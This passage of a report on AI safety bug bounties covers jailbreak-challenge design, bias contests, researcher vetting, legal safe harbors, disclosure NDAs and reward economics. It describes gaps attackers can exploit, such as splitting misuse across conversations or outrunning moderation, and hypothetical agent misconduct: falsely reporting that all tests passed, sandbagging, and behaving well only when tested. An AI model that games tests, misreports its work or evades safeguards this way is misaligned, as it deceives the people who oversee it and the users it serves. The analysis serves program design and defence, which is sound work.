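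- The rule about moderation makes the researcher beat the safeguards around the model as well as the model's own training.
- Paying only the first to succeed settles who gets the top prize.

OpenAI's next version, for GPT-5.5, was narrower. It used five biology questions and accepted only attacks made in Codex Desktop, an app for OpenAI's coding agent. The ongoing program that OpenAI announced in July 2026 keeps a predefined biology challenge for GPT-5.6 and later models.

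The more questions a jailbreak must get answered, the harder the challenge is. If a hypothetical jailbreak gets each question answered 80% of the time, independently of the others, it has about an 11% chance of getting all ten answered in a single run. With five questions, the chance is about 33%. These figures don't apply to OpenAI's actual challenges, because real questions differ in difficulty and a model that answers one is probably more likely to answer the next. But a company still can't compare results across rounds with different numbers of questions by counting winners.

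A bigger problem is that the company would record that jailbreak as a failed attempt most of the time, although it would be nearly as useful to an attacker as one that won the reward. The attacker would get eight of the ten answers on an average run and could ask again for the other two.

Even a condition this exact requires judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a reply counts as an answer. A model might respond to all ten questions and get half of them wrong. Anthropic's 2024 announcement similarly defined a universal jailbreak as one that gets a set number of specific harmful questions answered. Anthropic's current program grades how detailed and accurate the replies are and pays on a sliding scale. This rewards partial successes, but researchers can't work out their own score because the rubric is internal and Anthropic applies it at its sole discretion. OpenAI's condition is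 clearer, though OpenAI may also pay something for a partial success.

### What a fixed challenge misses

A narrow jailbreak can be enough for a trained biologist who is stuck on one step of a harmful project and needs one answer. A prompt that reliably supplies that answer would still fail a ten-question challenge, which best represents an attacker who knows little and needs help throughout.

It also leaves out misuse that takes many steps. Someone could spread a project over weeks of separate conversations, none of which looks alarming by itself. OpenAI's conditions exclude this because they require one prompt and a clean chat. To test for it, staff would have to judge what a person had learned from the whole series of conversations, and they could no longer check a submission by running it once.

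The moderation rule also has a gap. If a model gives a dangerous answer and OpenAI then flags the account, the researcher hasn't met the condition, but an attacker willing to lose an account still has the answer. Whether this matters depends on how quickly OpenAI acts and how much the model has written by then.

A short list of questions leaves some topics out. OpenAI dropped chemistry between the two rounds. Anthropic's 2024 program covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks, while its current model safety program covers only biological ones. A company with a short list is also tempted to improve its defenses against those particular questions. It could guard against this by keeping some questions hidden and testing every promising prompt on them too. A jailbreak that works on all the listed questions but none of the hidden ones is less universal than it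 looked. One that narrowly fails on the list but does well on the hidden questions still deserves attention.

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 instead compares the model with other tools. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but sees little danger in Fable 5 finding ones they can. This comparison can cover cases that nobody thought to list. However, researchers can't tell what a finding is worth without trying rival models, and the answer may change when somebody releases a new one. A jailbreak that produced help with ordinary scams, captcha solving or cryptocurrency theft would probably not count, because Anthropic doesn't design its cyber classifiers to stop those, although it blocks some such requests by other means.

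### Bias and other harms without an attacker

Suppose a company sells an AI system that screens job applications, and the system ranks equally qualified people lower if their names are common in one ethnic group. This happens when the employer uses the product as intended, without anyone breaking in or getting the model to say something forbidden. The people harmed may never learn that the system exists. None of the five programs in the table lists this as a flaw it pays for. Google's 2023 rules sent people to separate reporting channels for other problems with content, such as false statements and possible copyright violations.

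Twitter tried paying for reports of bias in 2021. The year before, users had complained that its software for cropping photo previews favored white faces. The software used a model that predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. Twitter's researchers tested it and found an 8% departure from equal treatment in favor of women over men, and 4% in favor of white people over Black people. By May 2021, the company had largely stopped cropping photos this way.

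At the end of July, Twitter released the model and its code and gave the public about a week to show what other harms the model could cause. HackerOne hosted the contest, which had a top prize of $3,500, and Twitter announced the winners at the DEF CON hacker conference in August.

Twitter's scoring rubric started from the type of harm, such as stereotyping a group or leaving it out of view. The score also depended on how badly the harm affected people, how many users it could reach and how likely it was. Entrants earned credit for a clear, well-justified case and proposed a score for their own work. The rubric let the judges compare different kinds of findings, but they still had to decide whether, for example, leaving somebody out of a photo is worse than stereotyping them.

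Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and recorded which changes made the model rate a face as more eye-catching. The model tended to give higher ratings to faces that looked younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. The team HALT AI came second for showing that the model could crop older and disabled people out of group photos. Roya Pakzad came third for showing that it favored Latin script over Arabic in images containing both. Another prize went to an entry showing that the model favored emoji with lighter skin tones.

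These findings went well beyond the comparisons of race and gender that Twitter had published, which is a good reason to ask outsiders. They were also unusually easy to check, because anyone could download the model, run the same face through it and get the same score. Today's chatbots are much harder to test, because they can answer differently each time and their makers usually keep the models private.

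The contest is weaker evidence that companies will pay for reports of bias in products they depend on. Twitter had already removed most of the feature, so a damaging result couldn't force an expensive repair. Twitter never made the contest a standing program, and in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, it laid off the team that ran the contest.

In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harms caused by AI, published *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?*, by Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues. They studied security bounties, partly by interviewing people who knew them well, to see what might also work for algorithmic harms. They thought bounties could help, but that companies would have to change more than the list of eligible flaws. Security programs recruit people with technical skills, but the people best placed to notice a discriminatory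 system are often those it discriminates against.

The report also discusses redress for the people harmed, but a bounty offers them little because it pays the person who finds the flaw. This seldom matters in a software bounty, because the company can fix the flaw before anybody loses anything. But paying a researcher who demonstrates bias in a screening system does nothing for the thousands of applicants the system may already have rejected.

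### Could deception be in scope?

A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users want, for example by deceiving them. Google puts misaligned behavior in the same category as jailbreaks. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the company asking people to report alignment issues through the feedback tools in its products rather than through the bounty.

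OpenAI's safety bounty comes closer. It covers harmful agent actions that its rules don't list, provided the researcher can point to plausible and material harm. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* lists the Atlas browser and the Codex coding agent among the products covered, along with the connections that let agents use other apps, such as email. But ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that an eligible flaw must be one an attacker can abuse, and there is no attacker when an agent deletes its user's files on its own initiative. OpenAI could still accept such a report under its case-by-case clause, but that clause requires a discrete remedy, and there may not be one.

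However, OpenAI has paid for findings of misaligned behavior through a contest with a fixed period and prize sum. In August 2025 it offered $500,000 in prizes on the data science site Kaggle for undiscovered flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. It suggested looking for flaws such as deception, sabotage and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). A panel judged entries on criteria such as severity, novelty and reproducibility.

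Deception is harder to prove than an access flaw. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to run 200 tests, and it runs 150 but reports that all 200 passed. The logs prove that the report is false, as firmly as the invoice on the screen proved the access flaw, but not that the agent was deceptive, because it may have lost count.

To get further, the researcher would first have to show that the agent had the right number available, perhaps by asking it a neutral question about what it ran. The researcher would then change only the agent's reason to lie, by using instructions that allow a partial run in one version of the task and count it as a failure in the other. If the agent falsely claims a full run 2 times in 100 in the first version and 40 times in 100 in the second, a counting error no longer explains the difference well. The researcher would also have to give the company's staff the full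 instructions, so they can check that nothing in them invited the agent to lie or play a part.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A line in which the agent plans to hide the missing tests would be striking evidence, but not conclusive, because the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Outsiders also may not be able to see the reasoning. OpenAI treats some information about its models' reasoning as proprietary and pays people who find ways to extract it.

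A company could avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the word "deception" out of its rules. It could pay for finding a task in which an agent makes false statements about its own actions at more than a stated rate, provided the task doesn't encourage them. Staff could check this from the logs, and they would need to consider whether the agent "meant" to mislead only when fixing the flaw.

Even so, bounty hunters will try thousands of scenarios and submit the worst results, including some that are contrived or that went wrong by chance. The company would need to rerun each submission with variations written by its own staff. Bounty hunters would also find it hard to catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because many of their scenarios would look like tests.

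### Whether companies draw the scope to suit themselves

Critics can find support for this charge in the rules. OpenAI's security bounty excluded jailbreaks when it opened, although TechTarget noted that several researchers had recently found ways past ChatGPT's safeguards. The company was declining to pay for a kind of flaw that outsiders had shown they could find. Its later safety bounty covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, which has more to do with protecting the business than with safety. It also covers ways to evade account bans, which is easier to defend because some of the banned accounts presumably belong to people who misused the product.

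Microsoft keeps broad discretion to reject reports. It may exclude a whole category of flaw while it investigates a broad fix, and it may reject a report that falls within an exclusion even if the report would otherwise qualify. The first rule is sensible because the hundredth example of a known weakness is worth very little. But researchers can't easily tell which categories Microsoft is working on, so they may learn that a category is excluded only after doing the work.

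The companies reply that they can reward only reports of flaws they can fix. OpenAI says of its safety bounty that "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements". This fairly describes what engineers can act on, and it explains why a complaint that a chatbot is too agreeable doesn't earn money.

Companies don't treat fixability as a general requirement, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for universal jailbreaks without being sure they can fully fix them, and Twitter paid for flaws in a feature it had mostly withdrawn. In each case the organizer had a way to judge submissions and a limit on what it would spend. Those two conditions explain the scope of existing programs better than fixability does. They also still justify leaving ordinary jailbreaks out of an open bounty, because the supply may be endless and the value of each one is hard to judge.

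Practical limits don't justify leaving out bias or false reports by agents, because a company could write a test for either and cap the prize fund. OpenAI and Anthropic did this for biology, which seems a reasonable place to start because the worst outcome there is a catastrophe. But starting there was a choice about priorities, and the critics are right that the companies made it themselves.

A company can still tell people where to report out-of-scope flaws and what they will get in return. Microsoft accepts content problems through the same portal as security flaws, under the label "AI derived harm". It may also publicly credit a researcher whose unpaid report leads to a vulnerability fix. OpenAI's earlier security rules directed people to a separate form for model problems and extended the program's safe harbor to research on them. The rules also left open the possibility of a reward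 for academic work on model safety "in some very limited cases".

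## Choosing who may test and on what legal terms

Anyone can report a flaw through OpenAI's security bounty, but only people the company has accepted can take part in its biology bounty. The main reason is that a successful biology jailbreak gives the tester dangerous information.

### What openness brings and what vetting prevents

An open program gets reports from people who never had to persuade the company to let them in. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes how researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude while taking part in OpenAI's bounty. They used a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum to reach an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. They submitted a proposed code change to prove they had access, left sensitive material alone and reported the flaws, which OpenAI fixed.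 The researchers might well have passed a vetting process, but the open program let them start without waiting for one.

Vetting is more likely to turn away people with unusual backgrounds. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology round, one Hacker News commenter suspected that the people best suited to the task were unlikely to get onto a vetted list. The top performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer, and vetting for biology experience might have excluded them.

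Personal connections can also affect who gets access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its research access programs, and that applicants without connections might hear nothing. This comes from informal discussions with colleagues, which the paper calls an imperfect sample.

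Vetting means that a company isn't paying strangers to produce dangerous answers, though anyone can still try to jailbreak a model that is already on sale. Vetting also lets the company show testers more, such as its list of forbidden questions or defenses it hasn't released. Anthropic gave government testers in the US and UK several early versions of its classifiers, and the testers found weaknesses both before and after release.

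### Joining a biology bounty

OpenAI asks applicants to its current biology program for their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI (2025) asked for more in the GPT-5 round, including a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The company also invites people from a list of biology red-teamers it already trusts. Those it accepts must already have a ChatGPT account and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before joining a separate platform for the bounty.

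Anthropic takes applications through an online form and invites successful applicants through HackerOne. Testers then use an email alias from HackerOne to open an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers. The alias presumably helps Anthropic distinguish accepted testers from attackers. Testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, but they may use it only for authorized red teaming. They also receive the list of harmful biology questions.

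Anthropic's NDA lets participants say that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need the company's permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has fixed, or to reveal the questions, the models under test, the classifiers' design or other participants' names. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

### What an uninvited tester risks

A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot outside these programs usually breaks the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account for that. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended people most often. It gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its images copied protected work. A suspension can cost a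 researcher hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and it ends any other research that depends on the account.

In the US, a company can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if someone accesses its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. A jailbreaker usually has a valid account, so the dispute would be about whether they exceeded their access by getting the model to do something its maker had tried to prevent. Longpre and colleagues say the legal analysis for attacks on AI models is complicated.

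Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also allows criminal charges against people who do this willfully and for private financial gain, which might include researchers seeking a bounty.

CyberScoop recounts that in 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But the department's definition of such research covers the testing of security flaws, and a jailbreak that produces hate speech may not count as one. The policy also doesn't prevent companies from suing researchers. In some countries, generating certain images is a crime whatever the researcher's motive.

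*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the disclosure project Disclose.io, examined ten recent state bills on frontier AI and found no safe harbor for security research done with AI tools. The bills regulate developers, and one from Michigan would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". That would give them a reason to block requests that look like hacking, including those from researchers.

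Account bans are a better-documented risk than legal threats for people who test models. The legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come mostly from conventional security research. In the one AI example they give, OpenAI sought to dismiss the New York Times's copyright lawsuit partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Even an unlikely lawsuit can affect what people study. The same researchers describe colleagues who chose milder topics, such as text rather than more provocative images, because they weren't sure how companies would react.

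### Legal and technical safe harbor

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary promises to people doing good-faith research, whether or not the company had invited them. Both promises would cover any behavior the company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy. In the proposed wording, the company treats their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under copyright law, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

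The technical safe harbor deals with account bans, which a promise not to sue doesn't prevent. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and it would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might go against its interests.

In return, researchers would follow the standard rules of a security bounty and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

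An attacker could claim to be a researcher, but Longpre and colleagues argue that one who broke the rules would get no protection, because protection depends on how people behave, which a court can examine afterwards. This argument works for the legal promise but less well for the technical one in biology, because the attacker may already have the answers by the time anyone reviews the account.

Some exemptions may need review in advance, and one proposal is for companies to delegate that review to universities or nonprofits. Each organization would approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse through its access keys. Meta has already given outside researchers access to its social media data in a similar way, through the University of Michigan. This arrangement would reduce favoritism by the companies, but researchers with no link to an approved organization would still have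 trouble getting access.

### Which companies have adopted them

OpenAI acted first, extending its legal safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators.

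In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) released a standard safe harbor for AI research that any of its clients can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that clients that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to give them a limited exemption from the client's terms of service, and to support them against claims by others. These promises apply only to a client's own systems.

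HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, is on by default in new programs, but clients have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks.

Anthropic has its own wording. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues criticized Anthropic and Meta for reserving "sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, and Anthropic still reserved it in its May 2026 security rules. In HackerOne's record of those rules, the fields for both standard safe harbors are blank, which may mean that Anthropic hadn't adopted them or only that nobody filled in the fields. The record for its closed disclosure program lists Anthropic as using the older of the two.

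Software companies can make more specific promises. GitHub, which hosts code for developers, promises not to take civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty rules. If a flaw also affects another company, GitHub shares details of the report only after that company commits not to sue. It reveals the researcher's identity only with written permission.

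Companies have done less to protect testers from account bans. The closest they have come to a technical safe harbor is the test account in Anthropic's biology program, where the company expects jailbreak attempts. But only accepted applicants get these accounts, whereas the 2024 proposal was mainly meant to protect people who hadn't been through a company's selection process.

### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

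The case for NDAs is that a working jailbreak is an information hazard, meaning true information that can do harm when it spreads. If a researcher posts one before the company can block it, anyone can use it. Even after the company blocks it, the answers it produced can still be dangerous to publish, because a correct method for making a pathogen would still work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, accept this but argue that current NDAs restrict much more than the danger requires. OpenAI applies its agreement to every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Terms this broad may prevent a researcher from warning a government, or another developer whose model has the same weakness. The public also can't check a company's claims about how well its defenses held up.

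Both writers know the process firsthand: Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They also have an interest in being able to publish. Katie Moussouris shares their objection and asks them why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". She adds that the person may not even get paid. Some jailbreakers skip the NDA and post their findings on social media, which is what the NDA is supposed to prevent.

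Anthropic uses looser terms elsewhere, as this comparison shows.

| Program | Who can take part | Does it pay? | What researchers may publish | May they tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security bounty | Anyone not subject to US sanctions | Yes | The flaw, once they have agreed the timing | Yes, about similar flaws in those developers' services |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing | Yes |
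| Anthropic biology program | Accepted applicants | Yes | Only that the program exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic agrees to more | Only with permission |
| OpenAI biology program | Accepted applicants and invited experts | Yes | No findings | The NDA doesn't clearly allow it |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biology ones. The US government had just forced the company to act over Fable 5, so it needed to show it had a credible way to receive reports. That probably played a part, but the dangers also differ. Software makers can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, but there is no equivalent way to protect the human body against a new pathogen.

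This difference is a good reason to keep biology answers and working prompts secret, but not to forbid a researcher from saying, after the fix, that a universal jailbreak existed. An attacker would learn very little from that, since researchers already report finding universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models.

### Delayed and redacted publication

Suppose a researcher finds one prompt that gets the cooking assistant to answer nine out of ten dessert questions. With delayed publication, she could publish everything once the maker has fixed the weakness or an agreed period has passed. With redacted publication, she could say that one prompt produced nine of the ten answers and that the maker took three weeks to block it, but leave out the prompt and the recipes.

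Delaying disclosure suits flaws that a company can fully fix. Redaction makes more sense for a biology jailbreak, because the answers stay dangerous and a variant of the prompt may still work after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose combining the two. The NDA would permanently cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers notify governments and any other developer whose models are affected.

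Independent testers can set their own terms. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, promises developers advance notice of serious security flaws, including universal jailbreaks, but keeps its freedom to publish. Transluce wrote the policy to meet an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to have such a policy.

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the researcher instead of the company. The researcher and the company could reduce this problem by agreeing on the public wording beforehand, or by letting an outside expert see the full evidence.

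### Verified access for security workers

Companies face a similar choice when security workers want to use a model for work that looks like an attack. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected to block penetration testing, and even ordinary bug bounty work, until it could limit access to "known good actors". For other models, it handles such work through its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which it expanded on October 6, 2026. People join the program to use Claude with fewer blocks, not to attack Claude's safeguards. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the expansion also absorbed Project Glasswing, which had given organizations that secure critical software access to Anthropic's most capable cyber models.

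| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Main checks | Most users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business verification, a description of the work, basic account security | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | Proof of security work, stricter account security, background checks | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
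| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | In-depth review with the US government | 25 | None |

A freelance researcher who wants Claude's help confirming a software flaw needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The published instructions for the two biology jailbreak bounties don't mention an identity document, so joining them appears to require less proof of identity, although the companies may make further checks in private.

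The tiers differ greatly in how much the safeguards block. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

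These were multistage attacks, which Defense Access isn't meant to support, so the 46 blocks mostly show the tier working as designed. But Defense Access is also the highest tier an individual can get, so the model may still refuse to help an independent bounty hunter who needs to develop an exploit to prove a flaw, however good their record.

A bounty program could match its checks on testers to the danger of the test, as Anthropic does. An open first level could replace the forbidden questions with harmless stand-ins, as with the desserts, and would need no NDA. People who did well, or who could show relevant experience, would verify their identity and move on to the real biology questions. Only a small group would test a model with its safeguards removed. A jailbreak that works on the stand-ins might fail on the real topic, but the first level would still let an unknown person show skill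 without handling anything dangerous.

Anthropic also tells applicants to its program what evidence counts. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with two certified testers, public information about its services, a year-old business registration and a recent redacted report or client reference. An established team can use a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months as part of its evidence. Applicants can reapply after seven days, and those who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait. The organizers of the biology bounties promise only to review applications as they arrive.

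Evidence of this kind is harder to find for jailbreaking, which has few recognized qualifications, but past valid reports and contest results could serve instead. A bounty shouldn't copy the rule that keeps individuals out of the higher tiers, since much of its value comes from people who work alone. An identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do, so a program would still have to monitor how people use their test accounts.

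### What to check before testing

A researcher should be able to find answers to these questions in a program's rules, or get them from the company in writing:

1. Do the rules cover this kind of test? A safe harbor in a security bounty may not protect a jailbreak that the same bounty excludes.
2. Does the company promise not to sue, and does it name computer misuse law, copyright law and its own terms of service? A general welcome to good-faith hackers is not the same promise.
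3. Who decides whether the researcher acted in good faith? HackerOne recommends that the two sides try to agree, and look to common practice if they can't.
4. When does the protection begin, and can the company take it back? By HackerOne's standard it applies before the researcher files a report, and a later disagreement can't remove it.
5. Which account should the researcher use, and how can they appeal a suspension? They should avoid testing from an account that their other work depends on, unless the rules require it.
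6. Does the test touch anyone else's systems? A company can't promise that its cloud provider, or the maker of an app connected to its agent, won't sue.
7. Could the output itself be illegal where the researcher lives? The company's permission is no defense against a criminal charge for producing it.
8. What may the researcher publish, and when? The answer should also cover fixed flaws and reports that the company rejects.
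9. May the researcher warn a government or another affected developer without asking first?
10. What may the company do with the submission and the researcher's name? Anthropic promises in its security bounty to keep names and contact details private unless the researcher agrees or the law requires disclosure.

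## Setting the reward

Most attempts to win a bounty fail, so the reward for success has to make up for the hours researchers spend on failed attempts. It also has to compete with what they could earn from consulting, contracted red teaming or other companies' bounties. And it has to rise with severity, or researchers will earn the most by reporting many trivial flaws.

Rewards can rise steeply with the sensitivity of the application. In May 2024, according to a rewards table that Wang and colleagues reproduce, Google offered $7,500 for a way to run code in a victim's browser through an application that could expose the victim's whole Google account. The same kind of flaw in a low-priority application earned $100.

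### What a prize is worth per hour

Suppose a company offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. A researcher thinks she has a 2% chance of finding one and expects to spend 60 hours trying. Her expected reward is $1,000, or about $16.67 an hour.

That is an average over many attempts. On any one attempt, she has a 1-in-50 chance of earning $50,000 and otherwise earns nothing. If she took on 20 such challenges in a year, or 1,200 hours of work, she would still have about a two-in-three chance of earning nothing.

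Her expected hourly pay also depends on her chance of success, which she can only guess beforehand. With a 10% chance she would expect $83.33 an hour, and with a 0.5% chance, $4.17. The same prize can therefore be generous to a specialist and nearly worthless to a beginner.

The company can change these figures by changing who gets paid and for what. The table assumes 50 researchers, each with a 2% chance of success and 60 hours to spend.

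| Payment rule (invented figures) | Expected pay per hour | Chance that a researcher earns nothing | Company's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to everyone who succeeds | $16.67 | 98% | $50,000 |
| $50,000 to the first person who succeeds | $10.60 | 98.7% | $31,800 |
| $50,000 for a full success, or $5,000 for a partial one, which each researcher has a 10% chance of achieving | $25.00 | 88% | $75,000 |
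| $500 to every researcher, plus $25,000 to everyone who succeeds | $16.67 | None | $50,000 |
| $50 an hour and no prize | $50.00 | None | $150,000 |

If a company pays only the first finder, each researcher's expected pay falls as more people join. With 200 researchers instead of 50, it falls to $4.09 an hour, but the company's chance of receiving at least one jailbreak rises from 64% to 98%, and its bill cannot exceed $50,000. The company therefore benefits from publicity that attracts more researchers, even though it lowers the existing researchers' expected pay.

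Partial awards raise expected pay only if researchers can count on them. OpenAI says it may, at its discretion, give smaller awards for partial wins in its biology program, so researchers can't estimate what a partial win would pay.

The fee doesn't change the average pay or the company's total bill, but it ensures that every researcher is paid something. In return, the company could ask each researcher for a record of what they tried. However, some people would take the fee and barely try, so it works better with vetted testers than in an open program. It also shifts money away from the best researchers. Someone with a 10% chance of success would expect $50 an hour under this rule, compared with $83.33 under the first one.

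*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) describes how Google has used a version of this arrangement, paying established researchers a retainer for taking part regularly and bonuses for results. Jack Cable, a leading researcher on HackerOne, told Sridhar and Ng that he found this attractive.

Hourly pay is the most expensive option here because the company pays the full cost of every failed search. Under the first rule, it gets the same 3,000 hours of work for a third of the price, as long as researchers will accept an average of $16.67 an hour.

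### How much more a higher reward brings in

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage change in supply that goes with a 1% change in price. Sridhar and Ng estimated it for bug bounties using HackerOne's records of more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Their estimate for the median program was between 0.1 and 0.2. That program received four valid reports a month, so doubling its rewards would bring in less than one more a month.

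They compared programs, allowing for differences in industry, revenue, fame, age and the time companies took to resolve reports. They also tried to separate cause from coincidence for some of these factors. For example, they used the number of data breaches in the news to predict how many companies would start programs. They had no such method for rewards, so the estimate may partly reflect other differences between companies that pay well and those that don't.

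Sridhar and Ng think their estimate of how much higher rewards increase the number of reports is probably too low, because they couldn't account for severity. A company that attracts reports of severe flaws pays more per report and, since severe flaws are rare, receives fewer reports. That would make high rewards look less effective than they are. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits from the conclusion that companies with small budgets can run useful bounties.

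Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The program received about 13 more distinct vulnerabilities a month than the previous rate of roughly 37, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2. This is close to Sridhar and Ng's estimate, although the data and method differed.

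The result was very different for flaws in Google's most sensitive products. The number of these flaws rose from about six in 18 months to 20 in six months, while the average reward for them slightly more than doubled. The elasticity was 7.24, but with so few flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Reports of exceptional quality also rose, from 1.5 a month to 5.7. But for all flaws that Google's staff rated high or critical, the elasticity was only 0.26.

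Some of the increase may instead have come from a separate bounty that Google launched for its cloud products that October. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in the most sensitive products remained.

The number of newcomers hardly changed, and most never found a valid flaw. But a small group of highly productive newcomers arrived, and experienced researchers turned to harder targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that many participants come across flaws while using Google's products for something else, so higher rewards don't change what they do, while people who hunt for flaws for a living pursue the higher rewards. A company with a limited budget should therefore spend it on its top rewards, since raising every reward would mostly pay more for reports it would have received anyway.

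Companies probably don't have to match every rival buyer's price. Exploit brokers pay far more, but Wang and colleagues note that brokers want a much narrower range of flaws. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which draws on the company's work with researchers at MIT and Harvard, reports that price alone doesn't control the market for undisclosed vulnerabilities. It says that rewarding tools and techniques for finding flaws is a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of them. An AI company could therefore pay for a good automated test as well as for the jailbreaks it finds.

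It is harder to measure how much the chance to profit from crime reduces reporting. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that hackers report fewer flaws where they can easily make money from them illegally. But financial companies may also have better security and so fewer flaws to report. Sridhar and Ng also caution that their industry estimates are statistically weak.

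### Falling returns and newer programs

A reward that attracts researchers at launch may not keep them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the payments of 35 public programs on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most programs received a burst of valid reports in their first weeks and then fewer and fewer. On average, the weekly number fell by about a quarter each time a program's age doubled. Some programs, such as Twitter's, kept an almost constant rate.

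Researchers also faced falling returns within each program. Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff by multiplying the chance of finding a given number of flaws by the total reward for finding them. Later flaws paid more, but not enough to offset the added difficulty of finding them. By their formula, the expected payoff for ten flaws is a little over a third of that for one. Across all programs combined, it rises slightly with the number of flaws, so a researcher does better by moving between programs. They had no data on hours worked, so the real returns could fall faster.

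They also found that new programs drew researchers away from old ones. Each program that opened in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing program. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect of this kind. They argue that causation may run the other way in the earlier result, because companies might join HackerOne when they see existing programs getting plenty of reports. Their data also included private programs, whose invited researchers may be less likely to leave. So it isn't clear whether a new program draws researchers away from existing ones.

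Both studies found that older programs receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, a program at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to keep recruiting new people rather than trying harder to retain those who have already done well. They also suggest publicizing major software updates and temporarily raising rewards when they come out.

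### From software to models

These three studies cover conventional software bounties, and there are reasons to expect a different pattern for jailbreaks.

Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers work largely for reasons other than money, such as experience and reputation. A biology bounty offers less of both because its non-disclosure agreement stops testers from showing anyone what they found. Cash has to replace some of the lost reputation, so testers may respond more strongly to the size of the prize than software researchers do. But Google's higher rewards worked partly by attracting strong newcomers, and a higher biology prize can do that only if the company agrees to admit them.

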